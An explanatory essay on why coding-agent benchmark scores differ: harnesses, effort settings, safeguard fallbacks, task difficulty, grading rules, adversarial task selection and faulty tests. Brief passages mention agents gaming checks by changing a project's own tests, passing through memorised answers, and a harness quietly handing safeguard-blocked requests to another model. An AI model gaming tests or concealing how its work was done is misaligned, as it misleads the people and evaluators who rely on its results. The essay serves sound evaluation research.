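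This comparison has the same weakness as the SWE-bench one. Outside teams can adjust their harness to the kind of task on a leaderboard, while Claude Code is a general product. Gorinova and colleagues work at Tessl, which has built a system for coordinating coding agents, and they argue that benchmarks should measure such systems as a whole. They also cite the AI company AI21, which made more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs and found that how containers were allocated and how its software coordinated the runs could materially change the pass rate, even with the same model and harness.

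### What happens when one team runs every combination

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences when they ran every combination of two models and three open-source harnesses themselves. The models were Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, and the harnesses were Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. The researchers ran each combination once on the same 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a separate benchmark from Alibaba, for 300 attempts in total. They gave all three harnesses nearly the same instructions and a 15-minute limit per task.

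The harnesses scored 48%, 50% and 50% with Qwen, and 38%, 46% and 46% with MiniMax. The largest difference was 8 points, with a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points. The paper's breakdown of failures gives slightly different numbers of solved tasks, which would make the largest difference 10 points. With only 50 tasks and one attempt at each, the study cannot rule out a substantial harness effect, but it does not support one of 20 or 30 points.

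The leaderboards may show so much more variation for several reasons. The range tends to grow with the number of harnesses compared. On average, nine draws from a normal distribution have a range about 1.75 times that of three, and adjusting for this would shrink Claude 3.5 Sonnet's range from 29.8 points to about 17. The leaderboard submissions also come from different teams and dates, while Vats and Golev standardised much of what usually differs between harnesses, including most of the instructions.

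Some very large score differences can come from a poor connection between the harness and the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

Liu and Han also ran the most informative experiment on this question, because they repeated some runs unchanged and used the variation between them as a baseline. They tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode). All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted most of the others. The table shows those four models' pass rates on the larger set, averaged over any repeated runs, and the gap in points between each model's best and worst harness.

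| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.6% | 81.8% | 83.4% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 2.0 |

The first three models have results on 445 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 has results on the 391 tasks it completed in all three harnesses. Scores differ far more between models than between harnesses. In Claude Code, the best and worst models are 25 points apart, while the largest difference between harnesses for any one model is about 9 points.

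On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning an unchanged agent. Changing the model altered 26%. No harness consistently led across the seven models.

The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show how a single run can mislead. In the first run, its three scores were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent finished 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant after correction. Someone who made only the second run could have published the gap as a harness effect. Liu and Han mention a vendor that advertises a 2.4-point gain for its own harness over Claude Code, which is smaller than the 3.4-point gap in the second run.

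The harness did have a real effect in some combinations. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode finished 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses, probably because of a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han raised the limit and repeated 73 of the affected tasks twice. The number of passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076), which fits their explanation but does not quite confirm it.

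With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same harness scored about 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set. A gain from a harness on one model and one set of tasks may disappear on another.

Harnesses can differ greatly in cost even when their scores are close. On the 45 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in passes. Vats and Golev report a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between OpenCode and Goose, although the harnesses may have counted tokens differently.

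### Effort settings

Two results for the same model in the same harness can still differ in how much the model reasoned. According to Snorkel AI, the effort level on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a harness setting and not part of the benchmark, so the leaderboard can contain entries at different levels. OpenAI reported Astra's best result at any effort level, while Vals AI tests Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort.

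Scores at neighbouring effort levels can differ very little. On Artificial Analysis' page for Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 91.4% at maximum effort and 91.0% at the level below. Both scores are close to the top of the scale, so more reasoning has little room to raise them. Astra's best result on that page, 89.9%, came at "high" effort, so any run at a higher level did no better.

Turning off reasoning altogether can have a larger effect, but the evidence is weak. When Liu and Han did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 45 hardest tasks, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses. The 11-point drop is only five tasks, and they calculate that a test on 45 tasks would detect even a 13-point difference only about half the time.

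More effort also takes more time and tokens, so its benefit depends on the limits for each. A model that reasons for longer may solve a difficult task under an eight-hour limit but run out of time under a 15-minute one. A fair comparison at "maximum effort" needs limits that neither model reaches, or the same fixed budget of time or money for both.

### When a second model finishes the task

Some scores include work by a model other than the one named. Anthropic's safeguards screen requests to Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and block some on subjects such as cybersecurity or biology. Ordinary programming tasks, such as those involving passwords or security flaws, can also trigger the safeguards.

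What happens after a model's safeguards block a request depends partly on the harness. With Claude Fable 5, Claude Code automatically passed a blocked request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who looked only at the answers would not notice it. Through Anthropic's API, the same request produced a refusal. The evaluator could then count the task as a failure or turn on a fallback, which sends the request to the older model.

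Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores for both choices. Vals AI made 267 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, three for each of its 89 tasks, with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. A fallback model helped with 23 attempts, and the published scores imply that 16 of those passed. The next table adds a third option, leaving out the attempts that involved a fallback, and includes SRE Bench, where Vals AI found the largest effect.

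| Treatment of attempts with a fallback | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Count the result as it is | 85.0% (227 of 267) | 22.9% (60 of 262) |
| Count as a failure | 79.0% (211 of 267) | 10.7% (28 of 262) |
| Leave out | 86.5% (211 of 244) | 41.8% (28 of 67) |

Claude Fable 5.1's score on the same Terminal-Bench attempts can therefore range from 79.0% to 86.5%. This 7.5-point range is more than three times the 2.1 points by which the model trails Astra in OpenAI's table for Terminal-Bench 4.0.

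The first row shows what a customer gets with the fallback on, and the second shows what they would get from Claude Fable 5.1 alone. Leaving out the blocked attempts comes closer to measuring the model's ability, but only on tasks that the safeguards allow. Those tasks may be easier or harder than the rest, so the 41.8% on SRE Bench is a poor estimate of the model's score on the whole benchmark without safeguards.

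Evaluators of the earlier Claude Fable 5 disagreed about which score to publish. Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers, and Vals AI published scores with and without them. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark where the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks, reported the affected tasks separately. Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those that involved Claude Opus 4.8.

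Refusals also account for many of the remaining errors on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A model that refuses one task on every attempt loses 1.5 points, so refusing two tasks this way would lower its score by more than the gap between Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at launch. Anthropic ran its own test of Claude Fable 5.1 with the safeguards on, so that score may understate the model's programming ability.

### Developers' scores and independent scores

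A developer can choose the harness, effort level and attempt limits that suit its model, and it decides whether to publish the result. An independent tester has less reason to favour one model, but it also has to choose settings. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, some independent scores for Astra are higher than OpenAI's and others are lower.

| Source of the score | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
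|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch table | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Public leaderboard, in Snorkel AI's copy | 58.2% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Artificial Analysis, comparison with Claude Fable 5.1 | 59% | | 52% |
| Artificial Analysis, Coding Agent Index | 56% | 37% | |

Artificial Analysis tested Astra in Codex for the Coding Agent Index. Artificial Analysis's two scores for Astra differ by 3 points. Chance could explain that gap, which is about one standard error for the difference between two sets of three runs. All four scores for Astra are close enough that OpenAI's figure does not look inflated.

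Astra's gain over Sol is also stable, at 19 to 21 points in every row that includes both models. Its lead over Claude Fable 5.1 ranges from 0.3 to 7 points. Most of that variation comes from Claude Fable 5.1, whose scores span almost 6 points, compared with about 3 for Astra. The testers handled blocked requests differently, which may explain part of the spread, but run-to-run noise could also produce much of it.

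Scores from two independent testers can differ by more than those from a developer and an outsider. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 6.4 points above Vals AI's 85.0%. Both tested it at maximum effort and allowed a fallback model. If both made three attempts at each task, the difference is at least 2.3 standard errors, even assuming the tasks are as noisy as possible, so run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain it. The harness, the hardware or the choice of fallback model could have caused the difference, but the cause is not clear from either organisation's account.

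Taking Claude Fable 5.1's score from one tester and a rival's from the other could create or remove a six-point lead. A better comparison uses scores from one tester that ran both models with the same settings, whether or not that tester is independent.

### A common harness or each developer's own

The obvious way to compare models alone is to run them all in the same harness. The Terminal-Bench team built Terminus for this purpose in 2025. The team argued that agents such as Claude Code and Codex were poorly suited to scientific measurement because some stopped to ask for user approval and some worked only with their own developer's models. Vals AI used Terminus 2 for every model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the DeepSWE leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent for every model.

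Developers do not always follow this practice in their announcements. According to an online summary titled *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in Terminus 2 and reported 82%, with the kill limit set at three times the guaranteed resources, as Anthropic recommended in its own study. OpenAI's 75.1% for GPT-5.4 came from a specialised harness. The 7-point gap therefore reflects differences in both the models and the agent software.

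Testing every model in the same harness can still put some at a disadvantage. A developer may have trained its model to use particular tools, as Gorinova and colleagues point out, and the model may then do worse with unfamiliar ones. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on work done in one harness lost up to 29 points when they were moved to another. Their own tests found a smaller difference for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in either of the other harnesses, with 90% intervals from roughly 0 to 4 points.

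Testing each model in its developer's harness avoids this handicap and shows what customers can buy, but a new harness can make a new model look better. OpenAI updated Codex alongside Astra, for example, and its claim that Astra completes web tasks 1.9 times faster than Sol reflects both the new model and the new software.

The relationship between the two kinds of comparison is simple arithmetic. Let $S(A,h)$ be the score of model $A$ in a common harness $h$, and $S(A,h_A)$ its score in its developer's own harness. Then

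$$S(A,h_A)-S(B,h_B) = \big[S(A,h)-S(B,h)\big] + \big[S(A,h_A)-S(A,h)\big] - \big[S(B,h_B)-S(B,h)\big].$$

The gap between the two products equals their gap in a common harness, plus what model $A$ gains from its own harness, minus what model $B$ gains from its own. If each model gains between 0 and 4 points, as Claude Opus 5.5 appears to, the product gap can be up to 4 points larger or smaller than the common-harness gap. Astra's 2.1-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 could then be anything from a deficit of about 2 points to a lead of about 6 points in a common harness, before allowing for noise.

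Astra's gain over Sol is hard to attribute mainly to software. By the same arithmetic, Codex would have to add about 20 points more to Astra than to Sol. Leaderboards show gaps that large between harnesses from different developers, but both of these models ran in versions of Codex. The update could still account for a smaller part of the gain. OpenAI could measure that part by running both models in the new version of Codex, with the experimental note-keeping feature on and then off.

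## How task difficulty shrinks or widens a gap

GPT-6 Astra scored about 20 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Vals AI ran both models in Terminus 2, the gap was only 1.5 points (87.3% to 85.8%). Both models solve most of the older tasks, so Astra had little room to improve on Sol's score.

The amount of ability that a percentage point represents therefore varies. When the Terminal-Bench team released version 3.0, it published scores for six models on both versions.

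| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0. Both models ran in Claude Code, so the larger gap on version 3.0 comes mainly from the tasks and test conditions.

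### Tasks near a model's level

Exam designers have long used item response theory to separate the ability of a test-taker from the difficulty of a question. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply it to four coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, agent $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and the agent's chance of passing is

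$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Suppose agent A has an ability of 1 and agent B has an ability of 0.

| Task difficulty | A passes | B passes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 |
| −1 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 |
| 2 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 15.0 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 2.9 |

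The two agents differ in ability by the same amount in every row, but the gap in points is eight times as large on the middle task as on the easiest or hardest one.

For agents that are close in ability, the gap in points is roughly the difference in ability multiplied by the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of solving a task. Run-to-run noise also depends on $p(1-p)$, so the tasks that separate two agents best also give the least stable results. They are still the most useful tasks, because the gap grows in proportion to $p(1-p)$ and the noise grows only with its square root.

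A benchmark can have few such tasks even if its scores are near 50%. If half of its tasks had difficulty −3 and the other half difficulty 4, agent A would score 51.5% and agent B 48.5%. Real task sets can also consist mostly of tasks that are very easy or very hard for an agent. In an experiment in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each and passed 68% of the attempts. It passed 77 tasks every time and 28 never, leaving only 45 with mixed results.

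*FrontierCS 2* (2026) rates the ability of 12 agents and the difficulty of 48 computer science research tasks on the same scale. The median task's difficulty is about equal to the strongest agent's ability, which should make the tasks suitable for comparing leading agents. But every agent failed the same 16 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, passed 58% of all the tasks and 28 of the 32 that at least one agent passed.

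Liu and colleagues fitted the SWE-bench Verified results with a model that gives each task a second number, its discrimination. This number describes how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The benchmark gave 2.3 times as much information about an agent of median ability as about one in the top ten. Tasks that the top ten agents all solve or all fail had a higher average discrimination than the rest (2.52 compared with 1.82). These tasks separate 2023 agents from 2025 agents well but do not help rank the current leaders.

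These models assume that all the tasks lie on a single scale of difficulty, which is only roughly true. On one ExpertCrowd-SWE task, about how a library for background jobs should handle cancelled work, Claude Opus 5.5 scores zero on every attempt and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averages 75.6%, even though Claude Opus 5.5 leads the benchmark overall and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores less than half as much.

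### How much a ceiling explains

Scores near 100% leave little room for a lead, and the Rasch model suggests a way to correct for this. If all tasks were equally difficult, the log-odds of a score $s$,

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s},$$

would equal the agent's ability minus the difficulty of the tasks. Subtracting one model's log-odds from another's would cancel the difficulty and leave only the gap in ability. The next table does this for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and adds their scores on Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, for which Terminal-Bench reports three attempts at each of 70 tasks.

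| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.8% | 78.9% | 4.9 | 0.32 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 33.8% | 21.1% | 12.7 | 0.65 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.4% | 10.5% | 10.9 | 0.84 |

The gap doubles from version 2.1 to 3.0 even in log-odds, so harder tasks are not the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.8's two scores, 78.9% and 21.1%, happen to be equally far from 50%. If the tasks had only become harder, the log-odds gap would have stayed at 0.32, and Claude Fable 5 would have scored 27.0% on version 3.0, a lead of 5.9 points. So the ceiling at 100% explains only about one of the 7.8 extra points. On the science tasks, the lead is smaller in points than on version 3.0 but larger in log-odds, because both scores are close to zero.

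The highest achievable score may be below 100%. If 8% of the tasks in version 2.1 were impossible to pass, for example because of faulty tests, the log-odds gap on the remaining tasks would be 0.53, and most of the doubling would disappear. The share of impossible tasks is unlikely to be much higher than 8%, since Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% in Artificial Analysis' test. Very uneven task difficulty would also shrink the gap, even in log-odds. Either explanation fits the doubling of the range across all six models, from 0.57 to 1.12.

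Version 3.0 also changed the kinds of task. It includes database recovery, chip design and business decisions, and some models may be better at these than at ordinary programming. Grok 4.5 was 0.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 but 3.3 points behind on version 3.0. If the tasks in the two versions differed only in difficulty, only chance or different test conditions could change the order.

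Chance may also have contributed to the doubling. The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard for version 2.1 lists margins of ±2.0 points for Claude Fable 5 and ±2.5 for Claude Opus 4.8. If these are 95% intervals and version 3.0 is about as noisy as assumed earlier for version 4.0, the increase from 0.32 to 0.65 is about two standard errors for these exact tasks, but only about one for other tasks of the same kinds.

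A ceiling explains even less of the difference between Astra's gains over Sol on versions 2.1 and 4.0. In log-odds, the gain is 0.13 on version 2.1 and 0.84 on version 4.0. Assuming that 8% of the version 2.1 tasks are impossible raises the gain there only to 0.29. On DeepSWE v1.1, where both models score below 75%, the gain is only 0.07. Astra probably improved more at the kind of work in version 4.0, and Codex may have helped it on that version.

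### Level on DeepSWE, far apart on ExpertCrowd-SWE

Vrdoljak and colleagues report that Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 finished within 0.9 points of one another on the DeepSWE v1.1 leaderboard, between 71.4% and 72.3%. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four models' scores span 34.8 points. OpenAI's launch table lists higher DeepSWE scores for Astra and Gemini, but those are 0.3 points apart.

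The two benchmarks differ in scoring, harness and tasks. DeepSWE marks each solution as a pass or a fail, while ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit. The next table shows the results when only attempts with full credit count.

| Model on ExpertCrowd-SWE | Average score | Attempts with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
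| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% |

The four models still span 23.6 points, so partial credit cannot be the main reason for the contrast with DeepSWE.

The benchmarks also treat unfinished attempts differently. DeepSWE counts an attempt that runs out of time or context as a failure, while ExpertCrowd-SWE excluded and repeated attempts that hit the limit on steps or output. It excluded 27 such attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. If those attempts had counted as zeros, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored about 64%, level with Astra, and Gemini about 36%. That could erase the leader's 3.6-point margin, but it would barely change the 34.8-point range.

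On DeepSWE, every model works through a single command-line tool in mini-SWE-agent. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, each model has the kind of tools its developer normally provides. This could help some models more than others, but the effect would have to be very large. In Liu and Han's tests, changing the harness moved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score by only about 14 points, even on the hardest tasks.

The tasks are therefore most likely the main cause. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for current frontier models. Under the Rasch model, agents of quite different ability could all score about 72% on DeepSWE if most of its tasks were easy for all of them and most of the rest were too hard for any of them. Results for each DeepSWE task would show whether this is the case. Vrdoljak and colleagues call their comparison "indicative rather than controlled". A controlled comparison would run the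 same agents on both sets of tasks with the same limits and scoring rule.

### Partial credit and strict pass rules

Partial credit separates weaker models better than counting only the attempts that earn full credit. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads Grok 4.6 by 7.8 points on average score but by 2.8 points on the share of attempts with full credit, because both models rarely finish a whole task. Partial credit also makes nearly every task useful for comparing models. Of the 699 model-task combinations on ExpertCrowd-SWE, only 26 earned full credit on every attempt and 14 earned nothing on any attempt.

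Partial credit can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent completes 90% of every task, while another finishes half of the tasks completely and 40% of each of the others. The first agent wins by 90% to 70% with partial credit but loses by 0% to 50% under pass-or-fail scoring. A developer who will finish the work by hand may prefer the first agent, but someone who needs working software without further effort would choose the second.

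Grading rules also affect the gap. ExpertCrowd-SWE caps the score of any attempt that misses an essential requirement and gives zero to any that breaks a basic condition, for example by changing the project's own tests. Without these two rules, Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Astra would be 4.4 points instead of 3.6.

A strict pass rule can make a moderate improvement look large. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 engineering tasks with an average of about six essential criteria each, some of which concern the agent's judgment or the honesty of its report. An attempt passes only if it meets all of them. Claude Fable 5.2 passes 52.2% of its attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 passes 32.2%. If six criteria were independent and equally difficult, an agent that met each one 90% of the time would pass 53% of its attempts, and one that met each 83% of the time would pass 33%. A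 seven-point gain on each criterion would thus raise the pass rate by 20 points. Real criteria are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but the 20-point gain does not mean that the share of the work Claude Fable 5.2 does correctly is 20 points higher.

### Removing the tasks that every model solves

The Terminal-Bench team calls a task saturated when all the latest models solve it on all five attempts. It removed two such tasks for version 4.0. Keeping them would have reduced Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 from 2.1 points to 2.0.

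Removing many saturated tasks has a more visible effect. When Liu and colleagues rescored SWE-bench Verified on 209 of its 500 tasks, the spread of the top thirty agents' scores more than doubled, but no neighbouring pair became distinguishable. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the first agent in a pair solves, and $c$ the number that only the second solves. Removing saturated tasks reduces the total number of tasks, $N$, but does not change $b$ or $c$, so the gap between the two agents, $(b-c)/N$, and its standard error for equally good agents, $\sqrt{b+c}/N$, grow by the same factor.

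With a split of 39 to 22, for example, the gap is 3.4 points on 500 tasks and 8.1 points on 209. The standard error also grows, from 1.6 to 3.7 points, so the gap is 2.2 standard errors in both cases. A reader who judged the 8.1-point gap by the 1.6-point standard error would be far too confident.

Three neighbouring pairs of agents swapped places in the rescoring because Liu and colleagues kept the tasks that were informative for the top twenty, not the top thirty. The top twenty agents all had the same results on the removed tasks, so removing those tasks could not change their order relative to each other. Each swap must therefore involve at least one lower-ranked agent, whose results on some of the removed tasks differed from its neighbour's.

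Removing saturated tasks makes each run cheaper, and the evaluator can spend the savings on new tasks or more attempts. But a saturated task can still show that a new model has become worse at something its predecessors could do.

A task that every agent fails may leave room for future models to improve, or it may be impossible because of a fault. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) recommends finding out why all agents fail a task before treating the task as evidence of their ability. On SWE-bench Verified, genuine difficulty seems to explain much of why agents fail these tasks. Before any of these agents existed, human annotators estimated that an engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 49% of the tasks that all of the top ten agents solve, but for only 14% of those that none of them solves.

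### Why versions 3.0 and 4.0 do not form one series

Scores from Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0 can't be compared on one chart, even though version 4.0 keeps most of version 3.0's tasks, as Snorkel AI's copies of the two leaderboards show. Snorkel AI's version 3.0 scores differ slightly from those in the launch announcement.

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6% | 37.3% | +2.7 |
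| Claude Fable 5 | 34.1% | 44.5% | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 53.9% | +11.2 |

Claude Fable 5.1's launch score on version 4.0 is 21.7 points higher than Claude Fable 5's score on version 3.0. With both models on version 4.0, the gain is 11.3 points, so nearly half of the apparent progress comes from the change of version.

Removing eight tasks can explain only part of Claude Fable 5's rise. Even if the model had failed all eight on every attempt, removing them would have raised its score from 34.1% to only 38.2%. The rest must come from repaired tasks, longer time limits, more computing resources and chance.

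Subtracting a fixed amount from the new scores doesn't work either, because the models did not all gain equally. The gains are still unequal in log-odds, at 0.12 for Sol and about 0.45 for each Claude model. Evaluators can avoid rerunning the models only after smaller updates. In Terminal-Bench's numbering system, they only have to regrade the old attempts after a change in the second digit, and they can reuse the old scores after a change in the third.

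Statistical models can place different benchmarks on one scale if enough agents overlap. Ge and colleagues do this by splitting an agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the harness:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{\text{model}}+\theta_{\text{harness}}-\beta_{\text{task}})}}.$$

The same pairing of model and harness rarely appears on several leaderboards, but individual models and harnesses often do. The method assumes that a harness adds the same amount to every model's ability, which conflicts with the SWE-bench results in which two harnesses swapped order when the model changed. It also cannot correct for a change that helps only some models, such as removing tasks those models refuse.

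### Tasks kept because a model failed them

Benchmark makers often get difficult tasks by running a current model on candidate tasks and keeping the ones it fails. Suppose models A and B are equally good and each solve 120 of 200 candidate tasks. Both solve 100, each solves 20 that the other does not, and neither solves the remaining 60. If the makers keep the 80 tasks that A fails, A scores 0% on the finished benchmark and B scores 25%. A successor to A that was no better overall but had different weaknesses could also appear to improve by 25 points.

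Real effects are smaller, because a model that fails a task once may pass it on the next attempt. A successor also tends to share some of its predecessor's weaknesses, so it may be at a disadvantage against rivals from other companies even when it looks much better than the older model. Selection therefore tends to inflate a model's gain over its predecessor, but it can raise or lower the model's margin over rivals.

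Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this bias on four language tests in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They trained simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the questions and removed the questions that the classifiers usually answered correctly. They did this with each of 18 models and compared the models' ranks before and after the removal.

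Filtering with a model of the same type moved nearly every model down several places and never moved one up. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. Stronger filters also made the order of the other models less stable. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The scores were then so close together that a few questions could change a model's rank. Human annotators also agreed less often on the remaining questions, so some may have been ambiguous or had wrong answers.

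The models were small and answered short questions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to coding agents. But the cause is the same when a benchmark maker selects long tasks because models failed them.

Current benchmarks reduce this bias in different ways. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks and kept the groups on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average scores. Using models from three developers avoids penalizing only one of them, but all three models are still at a disadvantage against models not used in the selection. Heiner and colleagues built every sudo L7 task around a failure by a frontier model, then ran several agents to check that the task was not hard for only one of them. Claude Fable 5.2's 20-point gain could still be partly due to selection bias if its predecessor's failures influenced the tasks.

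The task writers for ExpertCrowd-SWE ran Claude Opus 5 five times on each task. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, now leads the benchmark. Vrdoljak and colleagues publish no score for Claude Opus 5, so readers can't calculate from their table how much Claude Opus 5.5 improved on it, and it is unclear whether the task selection helped or hurt Claude Opus 5.5 against Astra.

A filter can also lose its effect quickly. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes legal multiple-choice questions chosen so that Claude Haiku 4.5 could only guess when it saw the answer options without the question. GPT-5.6 answered 51.5% of them correctly from the options alone.

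In some cases, an evaluator can undo the effect of a harder selection. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, write a score as a weighted sum over levels of difficulty,

$$\text{score} = \sum_h w_h\,s_h,$$

where $w_h$ is the share of tasks at level $h$ and $s_h$ is the model's score on them. Suppose one model solves 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while another solves 93% and 35%. On a benchmark with 80% hard tasks, the first model leads by 12.4 points. If only 20% of the tasks in ordinary work are hard, an evaluator can change the weights and find a lead of 4.6 points.

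This works only if the hard tasks in the benchmark are a fair sample of all hard tasks. If the makers chose them because a particular model failed them, that model's $s_h$ is too low, and changing the weights cannot correct it.

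## Broken tasks, memorised answers and gamed checks

The calculations so far assume that an agent did the work if it passed and didn't if it failed. Three kinds of fault can make this assumption wrong. Some tests reject correct work, which lowers the score, and others accept wrong work, which raises it. An agent can also raise its score by submitting a correct answer that it saw in training or found during the attempt, instead of solving the task itself.

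Suppose an agent working things out for itself would produce a correct solution on a share $h$ of attempts. Let $R$ be the share on which the tests reject such a solution, $W$ the share on which they accept a wrong one, and $C$ the share on which the agent passes only because it remembered or found the answer. Then

$$\text{score} = h - R + W + C.$$

More runs make the estimate of the left side more precise, but they do not separate the four terms on the right. If the faults affect two models equally, they cancel in the gap between the scores, but they often affect one model more than the other.

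### A two-point lead from memory alone

Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks have tests that require details missing from the instructions, and so reject valid solutions. An agent that correctly follows the instructions on every task would score 90%, unless it happened to guess some of the missing details.

Models A and B are equally good at programming, and each solves 441 of the 450 sound tasks. Model A fails all 50 faulty ones and scores 88.2%. Model B was trained on the original code changes and reproduces the required detail for ten of the faulty tasks, so it scores 90.2%. If the models' results match on every other task, the ten tasks on which they differ all favour B, and McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.002. B's lead is statistically significant and would persist across reruns, even though B is no better at programming.

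### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Some tasks in real benchmarks have tests that working solutions can fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a SWE-bench Verified task that asks the agent to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, read type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name fails.

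OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked for features missing from the description in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the 138 tasks were not a random sample. OpenAI chose tasks that o3, a strong model, often failed, and faulty tests are one reason models fail. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty and the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The audit also left out tasks whose tests accept almost anything, because o3 would have consistently passed them.

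When OpenAI published the audit, the best score was 80.9%, close to that ceiling. Scores have since risen well above it. Liu and Han measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 93% to 95% on 391 of the 500 tasks. If the 82 faulty tasks were spread evenly, about 64 of them were among those 391. The model failed at most 27 tasks in any harness, so it would have passed at least 37 of the faulty ones. Either some faults are milder than the engineers judged, since an agent can sometimes guess a name from the surrounding code, or the model had memorised the answers.

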